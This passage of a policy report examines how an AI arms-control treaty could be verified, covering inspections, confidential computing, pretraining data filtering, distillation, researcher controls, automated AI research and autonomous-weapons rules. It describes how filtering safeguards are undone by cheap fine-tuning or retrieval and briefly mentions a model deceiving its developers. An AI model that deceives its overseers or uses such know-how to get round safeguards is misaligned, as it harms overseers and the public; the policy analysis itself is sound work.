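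Choosing where to do the rerunning is also difficult, because inspectors need the developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest a small computing centre that both sides guard. The inspecting state would supply the machines and protect them from tampering, while the inspected state would control the surrounding rooms and everything that left. The developer could then bring in its model without letting much more than a verdict out. Nobody has yet built such a centre for a treaty. Baker and colleagues say much of the necessary technology is unbuilt or untested, and they expect that states could get around the sensors, taps and chip features until there is substantial progress.

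Inspectors might also discover a violation too late to stop it. Daley points out that they get no warning if they discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. A site with 100,000 H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, so monthly inspections would be too infrequent to stop such a run. Some checks would have to take place during training.

Even if inspectors confirmed which model a company had trained, they might not know whether it was dangerous. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that the abilities of AI models are advancing faster than anyone's skill at testing them. This is an argument for treaty rules on the amount of training, which inspectors can at least hope to measure.

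### Better monitoring is also better spying

Even if engineers solve all these problems, an agreement might become harder to reach, because better analysis reveals secrets as well as cheating, and a government that fears espionage will hand over less data. Daley worries that each attempt to fix one part of this problem can make another part worse.

If a laboratory reported every day how much of its computing power it used for declared training, one report would be harmless, but a rival might learn from a year of them when the laboratory starts its big runs and how long it takes to release a model after training. The rival could learn more by combining the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and published research.

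If the laboratory's government cut back the reports, politicians, generals and officials in the rival country whose consent the treaty needed could object that the checks were too weak. Satisfying them would take more intrusive monitoring, which would increase the original fear of espionage. Daley concludes that stronger tools can narrow the range of terms both countries would accept.

The argument is persuasive, although there is no AI treaty to test it on. It seems strongest for tools that need the inspected state's help, such as network taps and activity logs. A government can refuse to hand over a log, but it can do little about a satellite. Better satellites made the arms agreements of the 1970s possible without inspectors, and better ways of finding data centres from outside would probably help in the same way. However, it is the outside methods that stop working when the training limit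 is low.

### Three inspections or seven

In the test-ban talks of 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Better seismology would not have shown who was right, because no scientific fact made seven adequate and three inadequate. As a hypothetical example, if seismographs had picked up 50 unexplained tremors a year and one of them was a secret bomb test, inspectors who chose sites at random would have had a 6 per cent chance of visiting the right one with three inspections and a 14 per cent chance with seven. They would have done better by going to the most suspicious sites first, but the two sides would still have had to decide what chance of detection was enough.

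An official who thought that one secret test could change the balance of power would have wanted far more than seven inspections, while one who thought that even a small chance of exposure would deter the Soviet Union might have settled for three. Scientists could work out how small an explosion the instruments would detect, but they couldn't settle this disagreement.

The same is true of AI. In the earlier example, inspectors need 60 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding a false record, and 90 for a 99 per cent chance. Governments would have to decide which chance to aim for, how large a secret training run the system must be able to catch, and how quickly. Daley expects opponents of a treaty to treat every conceivable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it. Some of their objections would be right, but others would be attempts to block the treaty by demanding something that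 engineers could not deliver.

To settle some of this early, Daley suggests that independent teams test the monitoring tools against cheating methods both sides have agreed to consider. The teams would publish how uncertain the results were, but not instructions for evasion. That would make it harder to invent new technical objections whenever an agreement came close, though politicians who did not trust the testers could still ignore their findings.

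### Proving compliance without showing the work

The most direct reply to Daley is Harack's (2026) argument in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI agreements credible without requiring states or companies to reveal their secrets. A machine would examine the sensitive material, and inspectors would learn only whether the rules had been broken.

Such a system would protect some secrets very well. A yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit of information, so a thousand answers a day for a year would come to about 46 kilobytes, roughly the size of a short story in plain text. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, about three million times as much, so nobody could steal it that way. But 46 kilobytes is enough to reveal how often a laboratory trains models and when its data centres break down, which is the kind of leak that worries Daley.

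One way to keep the material private is Confidential Computing, a feature of some chips that lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried it for safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The technology is promising for partners on good terms. But Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable, and a hostile intelligence service would try much harder to break them than a business partner would.

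Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually offer a better way to check what a data centre runs. They let someone show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data that went into it, but producing them is slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing cryptographic proofs can take hundreds of seconds for a single query to a model with billions of parameters, and training a model takes far more computation than answering a query.

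Anchuri and colleagues propose a method for checking a model's answers that takes less computation. The company running the model first commits to a digital fingerprint of every step in the calculation, so it can't change the steps later. The checker then picks a few random paths through the calculation and asks to see only the steps along them. This has a good chance of catching a company that has secretly used a different model, but it isn't a complete proof. The method was designed for customers of cloud services, who have far less to fear from cheating than a rival state does.

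The design in the MIRI working paper similarly relies for now on repeated calculation, cross-checks and physical monitoring, and would switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they become viable. Daley notes that recent research has measured and reduced the information leaked in six narrow verification tasks. But a treaty would involve many such tasks, repeated for years, and a government could combine the answers with everything its spies had found.

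So the reply to Daley is partly right. Inspectors could use checks that disclose little to confirm how a developer trained its models without exposing the models or code, which would remove one of the main objections to inspection. These checks would probably still reveal the pace of a country's AI programme, and they could not determine how much doubt its rivals should accept. Governments might tolerate revealing the pace, since they told each other where their nuclear missiles were during the Cold War.

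Building the tools will take time, whatever governments decide. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the monitoring system for the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, and did much of this work before negotiations began. Daley thinks that is too long for AI, and suggests that laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists begin with short, unofficial trials of what each tool can detect and what confidential information it reveals.

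## Controlling data

A model also needs data to learn from, so a treaty could try to withhold data instead of chips, but data is much easier to hide. The 15 trillion tokens in the earlier training example come to roughly 60 terabytes of text, which fits on three large hard drives. Copying the text leaves the original in place, so even the owner may never know that a copy exists.

### What a rule on data could cover

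The broadest rule would cover the general text that language models learn from, such as web pages, books and computer code. Most of it is public, and every large developer already has a copy. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) points out that the most competitive models learn from enormous volumes of general data, so a limit on such data would restrict nearly all AI, including the useful kinds. If a government cut off the supply of new text, developers could have their existing models write more. Laws on general text therefore tend to require disclosure. California, for example, requires developers of generative AI to reveal the sources of their training data.

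Armies guard the drone footage and sensor recordings they use to train targeting software. By late 2024 Ukraine had gathered about two million hours of such footage. Outsiders can't easily get this data, but a treaty would have to restrain the army that owns it, and that army records more on every flight. Inspectors who watched the footage would also learn what the army's sensors can see. A country with no footage of its own could still train its software on photographs from the internet, though the software would probably be cruder.

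That leaves hazardous scientific data, which makes up a tiny part of what models learn from, and the answers that other models produce. Researchers have tested what happens when developers withhold hazardous data, and the United States and China argued publicly in 2026 about the use of other models' answers.

### Leaving hazardous text out of training

The best evidence that withholding data works comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material about dual-use biology removed. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which works out at about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP.

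The filter first flagged any text that contained at least two key terms from a list drawn from about 24,000 scientific documents. A small AI model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then decided which of the flagged documents to remove. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped this second stage and removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training set.

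The researchers tested the models with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test, against 25 per cent for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also wrote a harder version that hid the options. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

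The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, while safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles broke the best rival safeguard but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

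But when a filtered model received a passage containing the answer, it could use the passage quite well, so a search tool would undo some of the benefit of filtering, although a person with the same tool could read the passage without a model. None of the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful passage. Filtering seems to work for precise facts but much less well for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text. It would probably do little to stop a model from deceiving its developers.

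The filter was also crude. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, defines a much narrower set of topics for developers to leave out, which covers a tiny share of biomedical knowledge.

The models were also small. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses more than 4,000 times as much computation, and the resulting model might be able to infer the missing facts from the rest of science. Later experiments suggest the opposite, though on even smaller models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They tested removing individual words and removing whole documents, and both methods worked better as the models grew. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. When it was trained without the medical words, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model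 trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting computation only about thirtyfold.

Specialised biology models are a more direct test, because developers usually release them for anyone to download. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, leaving out those from viruses. The larger filtered models were clearly worse than unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but about as good on other proteins. Most of the decline came from one family of viruses, so the average may overstate how well filtering works on the others.

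When the researchers then gave the models the missing sequences, every model recovered nearly all of its lost ability, and even the largest needed less than $80 of computing time. The researchers put the cost of reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter at under $100. Neither figure includes the cost of obtaining the data. Viral protein sequences are public, so obtaining them costs almost nothing. The text that O'Brien and colleagues used could cost much more, since the project that assembled it, along with a set of test questions, cost more than $200,000.

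Filtering therefore works only as long as the excluded data stays unavailable. If a treaty required developers to leave certain data out of training but allowed that data to stay online, anyone with $100 and some skill could reverse the treaty's effect.

### Graded access to new biological data

Several proposals in 2026 would restrict access to the data itself. The most detailed, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts data into five levels according to how much it might help an AI model learn to design dangerous viruses.

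| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Basic data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with a log of users |
| 2 | Data on viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | Data on the harmful traits of viruses likely to infect people | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than those in nature | Screening in advance |

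At the top two levels, scientists would run their code on the data inside a secure computer system and take out only results that someone had checked. Researchers in England already study patient records this way. Scientists who trained a model on the most hazardous data could not take its parameters out.

An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, and private companies would have to follow them too. That would be a change in the United States, where many rules on risky biological research apply only to people who take federal money. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) calls the federal approach to the biological risks of AI "at best a patchwork".

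The scheme covers only data that scientists have not yet produced. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) noted that nobody can recall hazardous data once it reaches the open web. The biosecurity specialist Jaime Yassif thinks that trying to redact public data is "likely to be futile" and could harm public health work that depends on it. But she argues that most of the data needed to train future biology models does not exist yet. If she is right, governments can still restrict that data if they act before laboratories publish it.

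The levels assume, as Bloomfield and colleagues think, that a dangerous model would need laboratory measurements of what viruses do, which are scarce, as well as genetic sequences, which are plentiful. This may turn out to be wrong. They acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive, and that the levels would need revising if models generalised well from such data. The protein experiments are mildly reassuring, because those models mostly needed data from a given family of viruses to do well on that family.

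*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the worry that such rules might hinder the response to an epidemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That is sensible, but officials may not know that an outbreak is significant in its first weeks, when sharing data quickly helps most.

Scientists also have career reasons to resist controls. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes similar grades for the models themselves. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a university scientist responded that promotion committees took years to start rewarding open software, and that most would give no credit for a model released under controls.

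### Laws on data leaving the country

Governments already restrict some flows of data for reasons other than arms control. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has barred or limited the transfer of bulk sensitive personal data to six countries, including China and Russia. The rule covers genomes, health and financial records, and precise locations. For human genomes, "bulk" means data on more than 100 people, even with their names removed. The government wanted to stop rivals from using the data for espionage, for blackmail, and to build better AI.

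China's Data Security Law of 2021 serves a similar purpose. Companies must pass a government security review before they send "important data" abroad, and separate rules restrict exports of human genetic data. Regulators relaxed the requirements for routine business data in 2024.

Both countries' laws protect data as a national asset from foreigners, and neither limits what companies at home may use for training. American politicians want their own scientists to have more data. Senator Todd Young's June 2026 bill would create a single entry point to high-quality biological data, especially data that the federal government manages or pays for, while guarding it against China (Ripon Advance, *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act*, 2026). The bill need not conflict with graded access, since nearly all of that data would be at level 0. But a government that sees data as a resource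 in a race with China may not want to restrict even a small part of it, and would want proof that China was restricting its own.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects its answers, and trains a weaker model to answer in the same way. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when rivals do it without permission.

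Distillation lets a developer benefit from chips that it does not own. Suppose a Chinese laboratory collects a billion tokens of answers from an American model. That is about 4 gigabytes of text, small enough for a memory stick. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on it takes

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

or about 18 minutes on 1,000 H100s. The American company's data centres have already done the expensive work of training the stronger model and generating the answers, and no export control on chips would stop the text from crossing the border.

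US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of such copying in an advisory on 8 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Anthropic separately blamed seven laboratories in China for campaigns against its Claude models. In November Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. It found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated methods to train models on the output of American ones (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

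Companies can close suspicious accounts or limit each customer's queries, but a determined rival can look for another supplier. After Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down on distillation, many Chinese developers turned to Google's models, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*.

It is unclear how much distillation has helped China. EconoTimes noted that neither the American agencies nor Anthropic had measured its importance to Chinese AI as a whole. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, described how Zhang Yiming, founder of the Chinese technology company ByteDance, reportedly forbade his researchers to distil rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. He evidently thought that distillation offered a real advantage but that a large company could do without it.

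A laboratory still needs chips to build a model good enough to learn from a stronger model's answers, and distillation is better for catching up with the stronger model than for overtaking it. A treaty ban on distillation would be very hard to enforce, because model-written text is all over the internet and a developer with an open-weight model can generate as much as it likes on its own machines.

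### Why a treaty needs more than data controls

Controlling data looks plausible for datasets that are hazardous, expensive to produce and not yet widely shared. New laboratory measurements of dangerous viruses fit that description. Restricting them would also address a danger that compute thresholds miss. The largest protein model regained its lost abilities with at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/400 of the level at which Scher and colleagues would begin to monitor training. Controls would achieve little for general text, published science and the output of widely available models, because most of this data is already accessible.

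The treaty designs by Scher, Miotti and Aguirre all depend on counting computation. A treaty that relied on data alone would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but a country that deletes a dataset cannot prove that it kept no copy. The text that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their own models would take up little more than a gigabyte. Negotiators would also struggle to define what was forbidden, because a precise list of the most dangerous data would help anyone trying to build a weapon.

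Data rules could still usefully supplement limits on training. If inspectors were already rerunning samples of a declared training run, they could pass the data in those samples through an agreed filter. They would then know whether the developer had left hazardous material out of those samples, but not whether someone added it later by fine-tuning.

Even a narrow agreement on pathogen data would need many members. Bloomfield and colleagues think their scheme can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. A deal between the United States and China alone would not be enough, because a single laboratory in a third country could post the restricted data online.

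## Controlling people and know-how

A laboratory with enough chips and data still needs some of the few people who can make a large training run succeed. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in reports on six leading models, from 168 for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, and got 2,708. Some companies publish no such list, so the researchers estimated the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. Far fewer people can lead the work. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the compute budget for a frontier model.

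These researchers also matter because their ideas make every chip more useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer design alone cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. A laboratory that made a similar discovery could do the work of 7,200 chips with 1,000, and no chip registry would record the change.

Unlike chips, people can teach each other. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. If governments restrained the best few hundred researchers, progress would probably slow only until others learned to do their jobs.

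### Where leading researchers train and work

Most of the evidence comes from data on researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In a 2019 sample, 29 per cent had taken their first degree in China, but only 11 per cent worked there and 59 per cent worked in the United States. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced the 100 people in that sample who had studied in China and then worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and only ten had moved to Chinese ones.

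Recent graduates are more likely than earlier ones to stay in China. By 2022 the share of authors working at Chinese institutions had risen to 28 per cent, and the American share had fallen to 42 per cent. The Economist repeated the exercise for 2025 and found that half the authors had begun their studies in China. Nearly 70 per cent of those with a first degree from China had remained there, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Conference papers are a rough guide because they miss people whose employers no longer let them publish, many of whom work at the leading American companies.

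### Visas and recruitment

The United States has depended on Chinese researchers while making life harder for them. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long visa delays since 2018, border officials who searched researchers' phones and laptops, and espionage prosecutions that often collapsed. In September 2025 President Trump ordered a $100,000 payment for many new H-1B visas, the main route for skilled foreign workers.

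Hiring from abroad carries a real security risk because an employee might take secrets home, perhaps after a government has put pressure on relatives there. Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that American laboratories should keep hiring from abroad but vet people according to the risk they pose. That seems wiser than excluding foreigners, which can hand talent to a rival. In 1950 the United States took away the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist working in California. He went back to China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

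Visas also give Washington less influence than they once did. Yang Zhilin, who founded the Chinese company Moonshot AI, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. But the team behind DeepSeek's January 2025 model had studied entirely in China, as Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* points out, so the United States could not have stopped them by denying visas.

Visa rules only affect which country a researcher works in. Someone who moves from Beijing to California probably contributes more to frontier AI than before, because American laboratories have more chips.

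### Deemed exports and travel bans

Under the American "deemed export" rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even within the United States. Upadhyay (2026), in *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*, warns companies that ordinary access to technology at work can require an export licence. The rule exempts permanent residents. It also exempts published research, so it works better for chip designs and factory processes than for ideas about training AI models, which researchers often publish.

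China restricts the movement of its own specialists. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. Earlier restrictions had mostly applied to executives of state companies and scientists in sensitive fields. By September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese news site's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, notes that this was not a blanket ban.

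A regulation in force since 15 September also lets officials stop people from leaving China if they have broken technology export rules and may endanger "industrial or technological security". An analyst quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) called this a "wide remit".

Chinese officials had become more worried about losing technology and talent after the American company Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion. Beijing eventually made Meta undo the purchase, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The article, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, suggests that limits on specialists leaving the country may lead ambitious researchers to emigrate early in their careers, presumably before officials take an interest in them.

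The United States and China are trying to keep know-how from each other. Their rules don't limit what researchers may do at home, which an arms control agreement would have to do.

### Restricting publication

The United States has tried several times to keep dangerous ideas secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works for a private company. It is unclear whether this "born secret" doctrine is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop The Progressive magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case once similar information had appeared elsewhere. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid inventors to publish or even use their inventions, and officials have issued hundreds of such orders on cryptography.

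Cryptography is probably a better precedent for AI than nuclear weapons, because anyone with a computer could use its ideas. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP, released in 1991, spread around the world anyway.

Scientists have sometimes limited their own research. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, which ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. AI companies already keep their best training methods secret for commercial reasons, which slows the spread of those methods. But this secrecy does not reassure rival governments, because they cannot tell whether a laboratory that publishes nothing has stopped its work or is making progress.

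### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to do other work

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. Russia, Japan, the European Union and the United States set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994 and paid these scientists to do civilian research. The payments did not have to be large. The National Academies reported that a mid-level researcher earned about $100 a month.

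In a 1996 assessment, the National Academies called the centre "modest in cost, relatively noncontroversial, and successful". It had been running for only two years, and nobody could count the scientists who would otherwise have gone to work for Iran or North Korea. Later evidence was fairly encouraging. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists and reported in 2005 that about a fifth would consider working in such countries. Scientists who had received Western grants were less willing, though the grants may have gone to people who were already less tempted. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the centre, which later moved to Kazakhstan.

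Scher and colleagues cite the centre as a precedent for paying AI researchers to stay out of forbidden work and for tracking where they are employed. AI researchers earn far more than the scientists the centre paid, but paying all 5,000 researchers $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year. Rich governments could afford that if they believed the danger was serious.

The harder problem is that AI researchers have employers who want them to keep working, whereas the Soviet scientists' employer had largely stopped paying them. A government offering grants would struggle to compete with a company that could raise its offer and add shares.

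The comparison works better if a treaty has already shut down frontier research, because companies would then have no legal reason to bid for the researchers. But most of the people affected could still find well-paid work on permitted kinds of AI. The worry would be those who wanted to finish what they had started, and money might not change their minds.

### Interviews, whistleblowers and missing specialists

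People can also provide evidence of what a laboratory is doing. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union built up a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Satellites did not reveal its true extent. Western governments learned it only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, 17 years after the convention was signed.

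Five of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would protect whistleblowers, and four would use interviews or other human intelligence. Only two would monitor where researchers work. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that small sites employ fewer people and so leave fewer traces. Human sources, like satellites, are therefore less effective at detecting small sites.

The draft by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed provisions. It would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped an employee from reporting a violation, and would oblige governments to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe passage. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who work in neighbouring fields, and would place auditors inside some organisations. An interviewee's own government could supervise the interview to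 prevent misconduct, but its presence might also deter the interviewee from speaking openly.

Inspectors faced this problem in Iraq. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave them the right to interview Iraqi scientists abroad and to bring the scientists' families out too, but the inspectors held only a few private interviews before the invasion, all inside Iraq. China's new travel rules would create a similar obstacle, since a researcher whose spouse and children need permission to leave is unlikely to risk exposing a secret project. A treaty that relied on whistleblowers would have to exempt them from such rules, and Beijing would probably see the exemption as an invitation to defect.

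Monitoring where specialists work places fewer demands on them. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. If fifty experts on large training runs left their jobs within a few months and nobody knew where they had gone, that would be reason to ask questions. A few researchers disappearing from public view would mean much less, because AI researchers often move to companies that publish almost nothing.

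### The research ban in the draft treaty

A cap on training computation gets weaker as algorithms improve, so Scher and colleagues would restrict the research that improves them. Their draft covers four kinds of work:

- methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for training across scattered sites, or for evading the treaty's limits
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
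- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would class each activity as either "controlled", in which case officials would monitor it, or "prohibited". Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had been doing prohibited research.

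Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that not restricting it would be worse. If the computation needed for a dangerous model kept falling by a factor of three each year, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which might be impossible and would certainly be oppressive.

The argument is sound if a long halt is necessary. Anyone who thinks the danger is smaller, or that a few years' delay would be enough, has much less reason to accept a ban on teaching and publishing. Such a ban would also give governments a new excuse to watch and punish scientists. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligent AI in the hands of a few people would be a greater threat to freedom, and that narrow powers and international oversight could limit abuse. Those safeguards would be weakest in countries that already punish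 scientists for speaking out.

Officials would also struggle to decide what to forbid. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 in a paper about machine translation. An official reading a proposal for that work would probably have approved it as a specific and useful application. The draft lets officials revise the categories later, but they could not withdraw an idea that had already been published.

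Enforcement looks easiest for large organisations. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a ban on funding and publication would stop a lot of work without any inspections. But Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary hardware could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed. A small experiment might take 10¹⁸ FLOP of training, which one H100 can do in about 40 minutes. A secret group might still struggle to judge its ideas if Gundlach and colleagues are right that some important improvements help much more in large runs. To find out how good a promising idea was, the group might need a run large enough that inspectors would have a chance of detecting it.

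### When AI does the research

All of these controls are based on the assumption that expertise belongs to people, which is becoming less true. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The length of the tasks they could manage was doubling every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

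Research involves both writing code and choosing which experiments to run, and the choice has long seemed the more human part. Jaffe and Sherburn tested AI's ability to make it in *TasteVal* (October 2026), using eight open-ended problems in AI research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each problem. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

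The eight problems cover only part of AI research, and people still choose the goals. But if models can supply much of the skill, a country that has lost its best researchers, or never had them, can use software in place of some of them. Travel bans and visa rules would then offer less protection. A secret project would also need fewer employees, leaving fewer people who might report it.

Control would then depend more on compute, because AI researchers need chips both to think and to test their ideas. The amount needed to think may be small. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters could do a researcher's job while producing 50 tokens a second. Each token takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, so even if 1,000 H100s ran at only a tenth of their usual training speed, they could support

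(4 × 10¹⁶) ÷ (1.4 × 10¹¹ × 50) ≈ 5,700 copies

which is more than the entire technical staff of the top companies. If the job took a model ten times as large, the same chips could still run about 570. Satellites would probably miss a site of that size. The copies would need further chips for their experiments, which would slow them down and make the site easier to notice.

Training limits would not cover forbidden research done by existing models, since running a finished model is inference. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing such research. In August 2025 they judged that models were not yet good enough at research for this to matter much. The 2026 results make that judgement look out of date, and a treaty signed now would probably have to monitor what large groups of chips are running as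 well as what they are training. Companies can monitor customers who use a closed model over the internet, but nobody can do the same for an open-weight model on private chips, so inspectors would have to find the chips.

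## Banning or restricting particular uses

Hospitals and armies rely on the same chips, data and engineers, so limits on any of these affect both. A treaty could instead forbid particular uses of AI, such as letting software choose which people to kill. This targets the harm directly and leaves civilian work alone. It also needs less updating than a compute limit, because the same amount of compute produces more capable AI every year. The 1972 ban on biological weapons, by contrast, already covers a germ that someone designs with a chatbot.

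A rule about use can avoid defining AI. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon only by what the weapon does, so the definition covers both a drone with a neural network and an ordinary landmine.

Rules on use suit military AI better than frontier AI, and governments have mostly discussed them for autonomous weapons and nuclear launch decisions. Their main disadvantage is that outsiders can rarely see how an army uses its software.

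### The Red Cross proposal for autonomous weapons

A soldier who fires a rifle chooses the target, but a commander who launches an autonomous weapon chooses an area and a length of time. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a stored profile, such as the shape or heat of a tank, so the commander doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when. The law of war still requires a person to judge whether an attack is lawful. The ICRC concludes that the commander must make that judgement in advance for every strike the weapon could make, which is possible only if there are strict limits on what it might do.

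The ICRC would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon outright. One is any weapon whose effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain, for example because its software keeps learning after launch. The other is any weapon designed or used to target people directly. A tank stays a military target from one hour to the next, but a soldier may surrender seconds before the strike, and attacking him would then be a crime.

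Other autonomous weapons would stay legal, within limits. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars, and not a school that soldiers are using. Armies would have to limit how long each weapon operated, how large an area it covered and how many targets it struck, and could use it only where there were no civilians. Someone would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Where that was not feasible, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself.

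Such limits have old precedents. In 1907, for example, governments agreed that unanchored sea mines must become harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control. The limits are also fairly close to what most armies do now. According to the ICRC, armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians and with an operator who can intervene. But the ICRC also finds that armies are investing in swarms and in weapons for a wider range of targets, so the limits will probably become harder to accept.

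The ban on unpredictable weapons is much less clear than the ban on targeting people, and would be hard to apply. The ICRC names machine learning as a likely source of unpredictability. But a drone that recognises vehicles with a neural network need not learn anything after launch, and engineers can measure how often it makes mistakes even if they cannot explain each one. If users must be able to explain the weapon's behaviour, the ban might cover most modern image recognition. If measured reliability is enough, negotiators would have to decide how reliable a weapon must be, and the ICRC asks only for "a reasonable degree of certainty".

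### What counts as human control

The ICRC's proposal does not cover software that only recommends targets, so an army could escape all these rules by having a person approve each strike, however hastily. If an operator oversaw 30 drones and each proposed a strike every ten minutes, the operator would have 20 seconds to judge each strike. Real practice may be close to this. In 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported that Israeli officers had often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli army replied that its systems were only tools for analysts, who had to check targets independently.

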